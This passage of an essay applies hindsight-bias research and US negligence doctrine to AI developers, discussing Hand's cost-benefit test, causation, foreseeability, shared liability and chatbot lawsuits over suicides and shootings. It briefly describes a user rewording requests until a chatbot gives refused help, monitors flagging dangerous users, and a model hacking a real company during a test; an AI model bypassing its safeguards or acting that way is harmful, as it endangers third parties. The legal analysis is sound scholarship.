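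His argument can apply to the drawbridge. Suppose a student cannot tell whether the testimony supports a yearly flood risk of 4% or 14%, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 9%, below the 10% threshold, so the student would not hire an operator. A flood is 3.5 times as likely at 14% as at 4%, so after the flood the average rises to 11.8%, above the threshold. This student could vote against an operator on the committee and against the city in the trial without making a mistake. Some of the gap between 24% and 57% may therefore be reasonable.

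The legal scholar Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, earlier separated two tasks that studies of hindsight often combine: recalling one's own estimate and judging someone else's. He argued that it can be rational to use the outcome when judging another person's estimate. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends this defence to recalling one's own estimate, on the ground that people are often unsure what they originally thought.

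Hedden accepts that people can shift too far, or for bad reasons such as a wish for closure. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that psychologists have often recognised Hedden's two points, used them in their explanations and designed studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

The side-by-side experiment is weaker evidence against Hedden than it may seem, because Hedden would predict equal answers. The two farmers had the same information, which must have supported the same risk for both, so a rational reader would give both the same probability whatever happened later.

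Another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments is harder for Hedden to explain. They described two possible endings to the story and then told people which one had happened. The extra ending contained no new information about the river, but it greatly reduced the influence of the outcome, and people told of different outcomes no longer gave detectably different answers about the probability of a flood or about negligence. If the original shift had been a sound inference from the flood, it should not have disappeared so easily. Ferguson's footballers are also a difficult case for Hedden, because a narrow loss contains too little information to justify such large changes. Hedden is right that some shift is often reasonable, but people seem to shift too far in many of the situations researchers have tested.

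### Which remedies worked?

Warning people about hindsight does not seem to help much. In a third version of the drawbridge experiment, the judge reminded students that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard the trial without the reminder. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier failed attempts to reduce the bias by urging people to try harder and by paying them for unbiased answers.

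Instructing people to disregard the outcome can sometimes help. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) asked people to judge probabilities knowing the outcome, and later to judge them as if they did not know it. People gave lower estimates the second time. But this does not show that people can remove the whole effect of knowing the outcome when they judge somebody's negligence.

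Kneer and Skoczeń tested four other remedies with the farmer story. The table gives the effect of the flood on blame and punishment in standard deviations, first without each remedy and then with it.

| Remedy | Blame | Punishment | Detectable effect on negligence with the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before learning the outcome | 0.70 → 0.56 | 1.18 → 0.83 | Yes |
| Compare a good and a bad outcome side by side | 0.70 → 0.49 | 1.18 → 0.63 | Yes, but small |
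| Read about another possible ending | 0.94 → 0.48 | 1.22 → 0.44 | No |
| Hear an expert put the prior risk at 5% | 0.70 → 0.38 | 1.18 → 0.63 | No |

They then combined these results with those for the speeding driver. Comparing outcomes, reading another ending and hearing an expert each significantly reduced the effect on both blame and negligence. Making an estimate in advance did not, although it reduced the effect on punishment.

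Direct comparison is difficult to arrange. A court that hears about Alder's injury will rarely have a file on a matching developer whose release went well. Someone would have to find or write one, and the two cases would have to be alike in everything except the outcome.

Thinking about other outcomes is easier, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, also recommend considering alternative explanations of what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the judge in their experiment failed because students only had to think about alternatives, while successful studies had made people write down reasons or supporting facts. The exercise can also backfire, because people who struggle to imagine another outcome may conclude that the real one was bound to happen, according to research that Strohmaier and colleagues cite.

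Kneer and Skoczeń consider the expert's estimate the most effective remedy but warn that it gives the expert a lot of power. If the expert in the farmer's trial had wrongly given a risk of 1% or 25%, jurors might have trusted that figure too. More than half the participants still put the risk above the 5% they had just heard, so the remedy might work better if the figure were more prominent.

Another approach is to hide the outcome from whoever judges the decision. Some American scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that jurors could remain unaware of an accident when its victim is suing. Oeberst and Goeckenjan consider split trials impossible in Germany, partly because a court has to decide whether the particular harm was foreseeable. They suggest giving expert witnesses only the information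 the defendant had at the time. This would not work in a famous case, and many deaths involving chatbots have been widely reported.

A remedy also should not remove the outcome effect completely if the evaluator has an incomplete file. A regulator who ignored Alder's injury would still estimate a 20% chance of carelessness, when the injury should have raised that estimate to 50%. Mertins and colleagues similarly want evaluators to keep the relevant information in an outcome but avoid using the outcome improperly.

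### Experiments on blame for AI

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 examine how people assign blame when AI causes harm, but none isolates how knowing the outcome affects people's judgment of an AI developer. To do so, researchers would have to describe the same release decision to two groups and tell only one group that harm followed.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) come closest in one respect, because they asked people to judge a developer. In both of their stories about the developer, an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its rivals, and a user then ordered the attack. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user had only asked the system to make money.

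The 159 participants blamed the developer about equally in the two stories. People may consider skipping a test as bad as ignoring its result, but the user's instructions also differed between the stories, so we cannot be sure. Participants also thought the developer was highly able to foresee the harm. Customers lost money in both stories, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of that judgment was hindsight.

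In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. After the researchers told all the jurors that the law does not allow this, part of the blame often moved to the victim or the user. Every case involved harm, and the company on trial was the deployer.

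*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, for humans and machines alike. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compares more and less serious harm, but asks workers about their own responsibility when they work alongside AI.

Research on driverless cars offers some hints. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people assigned a lot of blame to manufacturers and governments when a fully autonomous car hit a pedestrian. They blamed the government more when the crash was severe, but this finding compares severe harm with milder harm and doesn't show how people would judge a near miss. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers because they expected the occupants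 to foresee the consequences, rather than because they thought the occupants had more control. If foreseeability affects judgments of developers in the same way, hindsight bias would increase the blame they receive.

Researchers have found this effect in judgments of doctors, footballers and company directors, and it probably applies to judgments of AI developers too. The remedy that Kneer and Skoczeń favour may be harder to use for AI, because it needs a credible estimate of what the risk was before the harm occurred. Most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues came within a factor of ten of the true risk. If an expert could tell a jury only that the risk had been between 0.2% and 20%, jurors who knew about the harm could easily settle on the higher figure.

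## Where the law of negligence draws the line

A juror who overestimates the risk Alder took may still have to find in Alder's favour, because an injured person has to prove more than carelessness. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a recognised kind of injury in a way that was not too remote or unforeseeable. The claimant has to prove that each of these is more than 50% likely. A developer that wins on any of them pays nothing, and luck affects each one differently.

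### Duty and the wrong kind of loss

A duty of care is a legal obligation to be careful towards somebody. American courts now define it broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom contest it. A developer might still say it owed no duty to a stranger whom one of its users attacked. In a suit over a Florida shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

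The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle. Courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physical injury and property damage, but recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and another whose model has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress. Neither victim could recover in negligence under existing doctrine.

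Suppose one fault in Alder's chatbot leads one user to take a harmful dose of medicine and another to lose their savings. Only the first user has a clear claim, although Alder was equally careless towards both and did not choose which harm each would suffer. A developer that was at fault can therefore escape liability by luck.

Judges keep the rule narrow because financial losses spread easily from one business to the next, and a defendant could end up owing money to thousands of people it never dealt with. Ramakrishnan's proposal would avoid much of this problem because courts would extend the duty only to cases where a model does something closely comparable to a crime or a deliberate wrong, such as fraud.

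### The price of a safeguard

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand, who had faulted the tugs without radios, proposed a way to measure reasonable care. In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. An attendant on board could have called for help from nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

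To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. The harbour was crowded and busy, so Hand concluded that the barge should have had an attendant during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss.

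Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of each extra precaution and the expected loss it prevents. Dogwood, another imaginary developer, is about to release an agent that runs factory equipment. Without safeguards, there is a 3% chance that a fault in the agent will wreck $150 million of other people's machinery.

| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected loss prevented |
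|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the commands the agent can send | $2 million | 3% → 1% | 2% of $150 million = $3 million |
| A second system that checks every command | $5 million | 1% → 0.5% | 0.5% of $150 million = $0.75 million |

Dogwood would be negligent if it left out the command limits, because it would save $2 million by exposing others to an extra expected loss of $3 million. Once it has installed the limits, it can leave out the second system without being negligent, and the remaining 1% chance of an accident is its residual risk. If the accident happens anyway, a court would treat it as bad luck. Dogwood would owe nothing in negligence, and the factory owners would bear the $150 million loss.

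Dogwood has to consider the safeguards one at a time. Together they cost $7 million and prevent an expected loss of $3.75 million, so a lawyer who presented them as a package could make omitting both look reasonable.

The answer also depends on estimates that may be inaccurate. The command limits would not be worth their cost if the true risks were more than a third lower than Dogwood thinks, and even the second system would be worth its cost if the risks were seven times higher. Forecasts as rough as those by Jones and colleagues often would not settle such a case.

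The burden of a safeguard includes the losses it causes other people. A filter that blocks dangerous medical answers may also block useful ones, and Ramakrishnan counts it as an advantage of negligence that courts can consider benefits to people outside the company. But jurors rarely make this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

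### When no safeguard would have worked

The legal scholar Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks courts in negligence cases look only for a precaution the defendant failed to take. If a model develops a harmful behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, the developer has not missed any precaution and so escapes liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be careless, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case about a diet drug. The court held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. Even with the command limits, Dogwood's release exposes others to an expected loss of $1.5 million. By the same reasoning, a careful firm would not release the agent if its total benefit to Dogwood and everyone else were only $1 million. Residual risk therefore excuses a developer only if the benefits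 of the release outweighed it.

This makes "we could not control the model" a weak defence. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A developer that said it could not control its model could even face punitive damages, because it would be admitting that it released something it could not make safe.

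Courts don't second-guess every risky choice. A lorry driver who takes a longer road for the view puts more pedestrians at risk, yet few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms about driving and sees no similar norm for releasing a potentially dangerous model. Such a norm could develop as chatbots become as ordinary as cars.

### Ordinary firms or professionals?

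Choi asks whether courts should judge AI developers as ordinary firms or as professionals, like doctors and lawyers. Suppose half of all developers, including Alder, test how a new model handles crisis conversations for two weeks, and the other half test for three months. If the court treats Alder as an ordinary firm, a jury can decide that two weeks was too short, even though it was common. If it treats Alder as a professional, Alder can win by showing that two weeks was an established practice, even if many experts disapproved of it.

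Choi leans towards the professional standard because AI practices change quickly and experts disagree. Software engineers have never settled what counts as reasonable development, and according to the US government's framework for managing AI risk, there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure those risks. Under this standard, experts would have to state in court what the customary practice is, which would make it public. Courts could still punish practices that are obviously unacceptable.

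The professional standard might also help some victims of financial loss, since the usual limits on such claims do not apply to professional malpractice. Adopting the standard would probably require a new kind of insurance and perhaps a licence to work on AI.

The main objection to deferring to custom is that a whole industry can be careless, as Judge Hand said of the tugboat industry. Medical customs grew out of long experience with patients, while the customs of AI developers are a few years old and come from a handful of competing companies. It seems safer to apply the ordinary standard to precautions a jury can understand, such as checking whether a test machine can reach the internet, and to defer to custom only on technical questions on which experts disagree.

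Whichever standard applies, most of the evidence of breach is in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide. Courts already allow a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen because somebody was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took care.

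Inferring negligence from a model's failure is only as sound as the assumption that careful developers' models rarely fail in the same way. Even a careful developer's model may give one terrible answer among billions. Terrible answers throughout months of conversation with one user are harder to excuse, because the developer had many chances to notice.

### Would the safeguard have prevented this injury?

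A claimant also has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Suppose Dogwood leaves out the command limits and the accident happens. The limits would have prevented two out of three such accidents, so it is about 67% likely that they would have prevented this one, which is enough to meet the requirement.

Now suppose the only available safeguard had cost $1 million and cut the risk from 3% to 2%. It would have reduced the expected loss by $1.5 million, so leaving it out was still negligent. But it would have prevented only one accident in three. Without better evidence about the particular accident, the factory owners would lose, and any developer that made this choice would pay no damages despite being negligent.

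In general, statistics alone can prove causation only if the missing safeguard would have more than halved the risk. Logs may be stronger evidence, for instance if they show that the agent sent the exact command the safeguard would have blocked. Causation is harder to prove when the missing safeguard is a test, because the claimant has to show what the test would have found and what the developer would then have done. Weil considers this a serious weakness of negligence.

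Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rule. When a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), writing that if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may find that the act caused it.

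Relaxing the rule shifts the windfall from developers to victims. If 100 accidents happened after developers omitted the $1 million safeguard, they would pay for none of them under the strict rule and could pay for all 100 under Calabresi's, although the safeguard would have prevented only about 33. Paying every victim a third of their loss would be more accurate, but courts usually award all or nothing.

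### Foreseeable in general, unforeseeable in detail

A developer whose carelessness caused an injury can still avoid liability if the harm was too remote from that carelessness. Lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and it depends largely on what the developer could have foreseen.

Suppose Alder releases its chatbot without testing its advice on wild food. A user describes a berry in a mixture of English and Welsh. The chatbot confuses two plant names and calls the berry safe, and the user is badly poisoned. Alder loses if the court describes the harm generally, as poisoning caused by wrong advice about wild plants, because anyone could have foreseen that. But it wins if the court describes the harm in detail, because nobody could have foreseen this particular confusion.

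Courts generally favour the broader description of the harm. Choi says that the precise manner of an injury does not matter as long as the developer should have foreseen its general nature, and doubts that a developer could escape liability by treating its own model as an unpredictable third party. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, reads the doctrine the same way. But "general" has no fixed meaning, so lawyers can still argue about whether the relevant harm is poisoning by a plant, bad health advice or any wrong answer.

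One reason to prefer a broad description is that nobody can list a chatbot's possible answers in advance, so a detailed test would excuse almost every developer. It would also reward developers for testing less, since they could then foresee fewer specific failures. And many precautions work on a whole class of answers. For example, stopping Alder's chatbot from calling any wild plant safe to eat would have protected the user in every language.

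The argument for requiring more detail is that any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Every developer knows that somebody will eventually rely on a wrong answer, so a test that broad would never excuse anyone. Selbst adds that the link between choice and responsibility weakens when people cannot tell whether a particular choice will lead to harm. Alder, for example, may know that one answer in a million will injure someone but not know which one.

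The best way to choose the level of description is to look at the precaution the developer omitted. Tests of foraging advice exist to prevent poisoning, so the harm should be described as poisoning, and the muddled plant names are a detail. If the user had instead picked the berries safely and slipped on the way home, the injury would have been unrelated to the tests. Selbst cites a similar rule from older cases, in which a person who carelessly causes a fire is liable only if fire was a foreseeable risk.

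Sometimes an AI system causes a kind of harm that nobody expected. The legal scholar Calo imagined a hybrid car that learns to save fuel by running its engine overnight in the garage, killing the household with carbon monoxide. In 2020, Selbst thought such surprises unrealistic because each AI tool had a single purpose and general systems were "at best many years off". That reason no longer applies, because developers now sell models that write code, discuss symptoms and operate other software. But Selbst also noted that more kinds of harm become foreseeable once people know a system could do almost anything. Before July 2026, a developer might have tried to argue that nobody could foresee a model hacking a real company during a test, but no developer can argue that after that summer's disclosures.

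### How much the developer owes

A careless developer that happens to injure nobody is not liable for negligence. If it does injure someone, bad luck can increase what it owes. Courts generally make a careless defendant pay for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of injury, even if the victim was unusually frail. Two developers that skipped the same test could owe $50,000 and $5 million, depending on how badly their victims were hurt.

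### Errors that are nobody's fault

Selbst is mainly concerned with people who use AI tools at work, such as doctors. Suppose a hospital misdiagnoses 100 of every 1,000 cancer screenings, and an AI tool would cut this to 50. The hospital would be foolish not to use it. But machines make different mistakes from people, so most of the 50 patients the tool misdiagnoses might have had a correct diagnosis without it.

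Those patients may have nobody to sue, because the doctor was right to use the tool and could not have known it was wrong in this case. Selbst writes that such errors stop being the operator's fault and become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology". As people rely more often on tools that are better than human judgment on average, more injuries fall outside negligence.

The argument extends to developers, though Selbst did not make it about them. A developer that built a good tool with reasonable care is not at fault for the errors that remain. Even people harmed by a bad tool may have no remedy. Suppose a careful developer's tool would have had an error rate of 5%, but this developer's tool has a rate of 8%. Even if the better tool would have avoided 30 of the 80 errors per 1,000 patients and still made the other 50, each injured patient has only a 37.5% chance of being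 among the 30. Selbst raises the same difficulty for claims that the tool was a defective product.

Ramakrishnan thinks worries about AI's opacity are exaggerated. Courts can examine a company's policies, release decisions and overall accident rates without understanding how a model works inside, just as they can judge whether an employer supervised an employee carelessly without understanding the employee's brain. This is a good answer to the problem of proving carelessness, but it does not help the 50 patients who would have been injured even if the developer had been careful. Selbst concludes that compensating such people will require something other than fault.

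### Reasons not to look

Courts need evidence of what a developer knew, which gives developers a reason to know less, as Ramakrishnan describes. Suppose Dogwood's engineers suspect a fault in the agent. If they investigate and confirm it, their report may later help a claimant prove that the agent caused an accident. It may also show that Dogwood knew of the danger, which could add punitive damages. If they never investigate, there is no report. Makers of drugs or cars face the same temptation, but regulators require many of them to test and report, and Ramakrishnan finds no comparable requirements for AI in the United States.

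A similar incentive affects how developers release their models. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's own service, the victim may be able to prove it from the logs, but if the criminal uses a downloaded copy, the victim may never find out which model it was. A developer that releases the weights is therefore harder to sue for misuse, even when releasing them is the riskier choice.

Defenders of liability can reply that test records also protect developers. In its answer to one lawsuit, OpenAI relies on its claim that its model GPT-4o passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". A developer without records could not say this, and a jury may consider the failure to test careless in itself. But records protect a developer only if the results were good or the developer acted on them, and a developer cannot know the results before running the tests.

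Lawsuits also reveal information. Claimants who have to prove carelessness search for internal warnings and rushed decisions, though they can find only what somebody wrote down. Past suits against carmakers have helped to start recalls.

Ramakrishnan thinks that making developers pay regardless of fault would solve only part of the problem at best. Claimants would no longer need to show what the company knew, but evidence of knowledge would still increase punitive damages and awards for suffering, and proof that the model caused the harm would become even more costly to the developer. Legislators could instead impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for the harm or to hire independent investigators. Ramakrishnan supports considering this but doubts that it would be enough without regulation.

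The economist Viscusi found evidence that companies have reason to worry about how jurors will react if they weigh safety against cost. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave invented cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service, including some about car companies that had left out a safety improvement. People tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives it would save. Awards also tended to be larger when the company had put a higher value on each life, even though it had taken safety more seriously in its calculations. The higher figure may have given people a larger number to start from.

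These people read short descriptions, without lawyers or deliberation, and none of the cases involved AI. Even so, the result is awkward for Hand's test. If Dogwood rejected a $5 million safeguard because it would prevent only $0.75 million of expected loss, it would be applying *Carroll Towing* correctly. But a memo explaining that decision could be the most damaging document in a jury trial, especially if people had died.

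### The cases so far

The best-known early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought against the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The ruling showed that such a case could go forward, but the court did not decide whether the company was careless or whether its chatbot caused the death. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury will decide those questions.

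The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including one for negligent design of the chatbot and one for negligent failure to warn of its dangers. The family alleges that OpenAI breached its duty of care by squeezing months of safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI says its testing was thorough.

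OpenAI also disputes causation, saying that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he reported suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if true, neither point would settle the question. A person with a long history of suicidal thoughts might still have survived without the chatbot, and the referrals could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the system kept detecting a danger and continued the conversation.

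Many similar suits have followed, and in February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve of them, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. A motion in that proceeding described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four used negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as proof of carelessness. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50, as Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In a separate federal case over a man's suicide, a judge refused in April to pause the claim while a related state case went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI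 federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That decision was procedural and did not address fault.

States have also sued, but mostly over a wrong other than negligence. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge in the eight state suits of October 2026 is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and Texas has sued under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A company can describe a carefully built product dishonestly, so a win for the states would not in itself establish negligence.

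As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of the cases against OpenAI. The families' allegations of rushed testing and OpenAI's account of its precautions both remain unproved.

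## When several parties could have prevented the harm

OpenAI both builds and runs ChatGPT, which keeps the list of possible defendants short. Other harms involve more parties. Suppose Elm, another imaginary developer, sells a model that suggests drug doses. A hospital builds the model into its prescribing software and switches off a limit on unusual doses because it raises too many false alarms. The model later suggests ten times the right dose, a nurse approves it, and the patient suffers a serious injury.

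A better model would have prevented the injury, and so would the limit or a more careful nurse. On the strict reading of control, nobody controlled the result, since it took three failures to produce it, while on the influence reading all three parties did. An evaluator can't divide the injury the way Cedar divided its 16 extra incidents, because whichever party the evaluator considers first accounts for all of it. If we first ask what a careful nurse would have changed, for example, nothing is left for Elm or the hospital.

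In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) relates this to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. AI agents can make the problem worse because both the developer and the user who gave the instruction can say they could not predict what the agent would do.

### Shares that add up are too small

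In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström studied teams whose members each put effort into a common product, where nobody can see who did what, only the total. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when somebody else bears part of the consequences.

Suppose three companies are involved with an AI system: its developer, its deployer and a firm that supplies people to check its output. An accident would cost $30 million. Each company can spend $200,000 on a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, whatever the other two do. Each precaution prevents an expected loss of $300,000, so all three are worth taking.

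If a court sees only that an accident happened and splits the loss equally, each company pays $10 million. Taking a precaution then saves a company $100,000 in expected damages but costs twice that, so no company takes one. Unequal shares don't solve the problem, because a company will take its precaution only if it bears at least two-thirds of the loss, and at most one of the three can bear that much.

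More generally, let s be a company's share of the loss, C the cost of a precaution and D the expected loss it prevents. The precaution is worth taking if D is greater than C, but the company gains from it only if s × D is greater than C. These two conditions are the same for every company only if each bears the whole loss. Holmström proved a general version of this result. He showed that when members of a team choose their effort freely along a scale and their shares always add up to the total, no way of dividing the total gets all of them to make the right effort.

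His solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the total, and to have an outsider keep the difference. Here each company would pay the full $30 million, the victim would receive $30 million, and the state, as the outsider, would keep the other $60 million. This would give each company a reason to take care, but a careful company could owe $30 million because of somebody else's lapse, and many deployers could not pay. The state would also profit from accidents.

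A better solution is to find out who did what. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing. If the other two have taken their precautions, a company that skips its own will face the $30 million bill alone, so spending $200,000 saves it at least $300,000. Evidence about each party's conduct therefore makes the verdict fairer and also gives each company a reason to take precautions. Without that evidence, everyone can leave the checking to someone else, as several developers and their testing supplier apparently did with internet access.

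### The user who gets round the safeguards

Suppose a user spends a week rewording requests until Elm's general chatbot gives help that Elm trained it to refuse, and then uses that help to hurt somebody. The user knew the harm was coming and could have prevented it at no cost by stopping. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a principle from Calabresi, later the judge in *Zuchowicz*, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Under that test, the user should pay all the damages.

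But damages hardly deter people who are set on causing harm, and who often have no money or are dead by the time anyone sues. It makes more sense to ask which of the parties who would respond to the rule could prevent the harm most cheaply, and that may well be Elm.

Elm could not have foreseen this particular user, but it should have expected some users to try and some to succeed, since the AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The harder question is whether Elm knew about the method. If people had been sharing it online for two months and Elm had done nothing, Elm shares the fault. Htin argues that developers should have a continuing duty to fix newly discovered weaknesses, because they can update a hosted model remotely at a fraction of the cost of recalling a car. But if the user invented the method that week and no expert had thought of it, Elm may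 have done all it reasonably could.

Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. This would put the blame on the person who bypassed them, as most people would want, but would do little for a victim who needs compensation.

### When a later wrong breaks the chain

A developer might argue that the user's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the injury. In law, a superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

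Older courts often treated deliberate crimes this way. In 1910, a Kentucky court heard a case against a railway that had spilled petrol, which exploded when a man struck a match. The railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the court did not expect the railway to anticipate a crime.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, takes another approach. If a defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk that someone would act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. For example, leaving a front door without a lock is careless because a burglar might get in, so a burglary does not excuse the landlord who did it. If the landlord's only lapse was a dripping tap, the burglary would be unrelated to that lapse.

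Safeguards against misuse exist because some people will try to misuse the model. If Elm carelessly left one out, and a user did what it should have stopped, the misuse would not normally break the chain of causation between Elm's carelessness and the harm. The chain would break if Elm's carelessness had created a different kind of risk from the one that led to the harm. Suppose Elm carelessly lets its chatbot quote the wrong price for a television, and a furious customer punches the shop assistant who corrects it. The assault would break the chain, because companies check prices to avoid disputes and small losses, not to prevent assaults.

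A later party's knowledge matters too. If Elm had told the hospital that the model sometimes multiplied doses by ten, and the hospital had switched off the limit anyway, a court would be more likely to treat the injury as the hospital's responsibility than if Elm had kept quiet.

### The Florida State University suit

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University. The widow of one of the men sued OpenAI in May 2026. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities had already said ChatGPT gave the shooter information about timing, location and weapons. The accused, a student at the university, has pleaded not guilty.

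The widow alleges that the gunman discussed loneliness, suicide, guns and earlier school shootings with ChatGPT over several months, and that the conversations together gave reason to fear an attack on the university. She says the system never passed them to a person for review. According to CyberScoop, she also claims that the product's unsafe condition was a substantial factor in her injuries. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor has since sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

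OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reports. A spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage harm, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*. The widow has told the court that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

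The court does not appear to have ruled on dismissal by early December 2026. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's separate suit against OpenAI back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026), but that ruling concerned jurisdiction, not fault.

A developer's claim that it could not have known is stronger than it may seem to someone reading the conversations after the shooting. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. That is about 10,000 false flags, so only about one flag in 1,100 is right. If the company reported every flag, it would send the police to thousands of harmless people, such as novelists, students and worried parents.

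But a company can take precautions short of calling the police. If a trained employee needed half an hour for each flagged user, reading all of their conversations would take about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. The chatbot could also stop answering certain questions once a conversation showed certain warning signs, which would barely inconvenience an innocent user. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a careful company would have looked more closely than whether OpenAI could have been sure of an attack. The answer would depend heavily on the real error rates of such monitors.

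The argument that the information was available elsewhere concerns causation. If a refusal would only have sent the gunman to a search engine, answering his questions made no difference. The argument is weaker against the claim that months of friendly conversation emboldened him, which a search engine could not have done. If the widow can prove that OpenAI had a duty, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure made a difference, the gunman's crime should not be enough to excuse OpenAI, because violence by users would be the risk it had failed to guard against.

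The suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, involve a different allegation about what OpenAI knew. British Columbia says that OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If this is true, OpenAI can't say in these suits that nobody had noticed. It has still asked the court to dismiss them, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. A company can notice a danger without having a legal duty to report it.

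### The deployer who removes a safeguard

The hospital knew it had switched off the dose limit, but Elm may not have known. Elm probably knew more than the hospital did about how often its model misplaced a decimal point. Leaving the limit on would have taken some staff time, which seems a small burden compared with a tenfold overdose.

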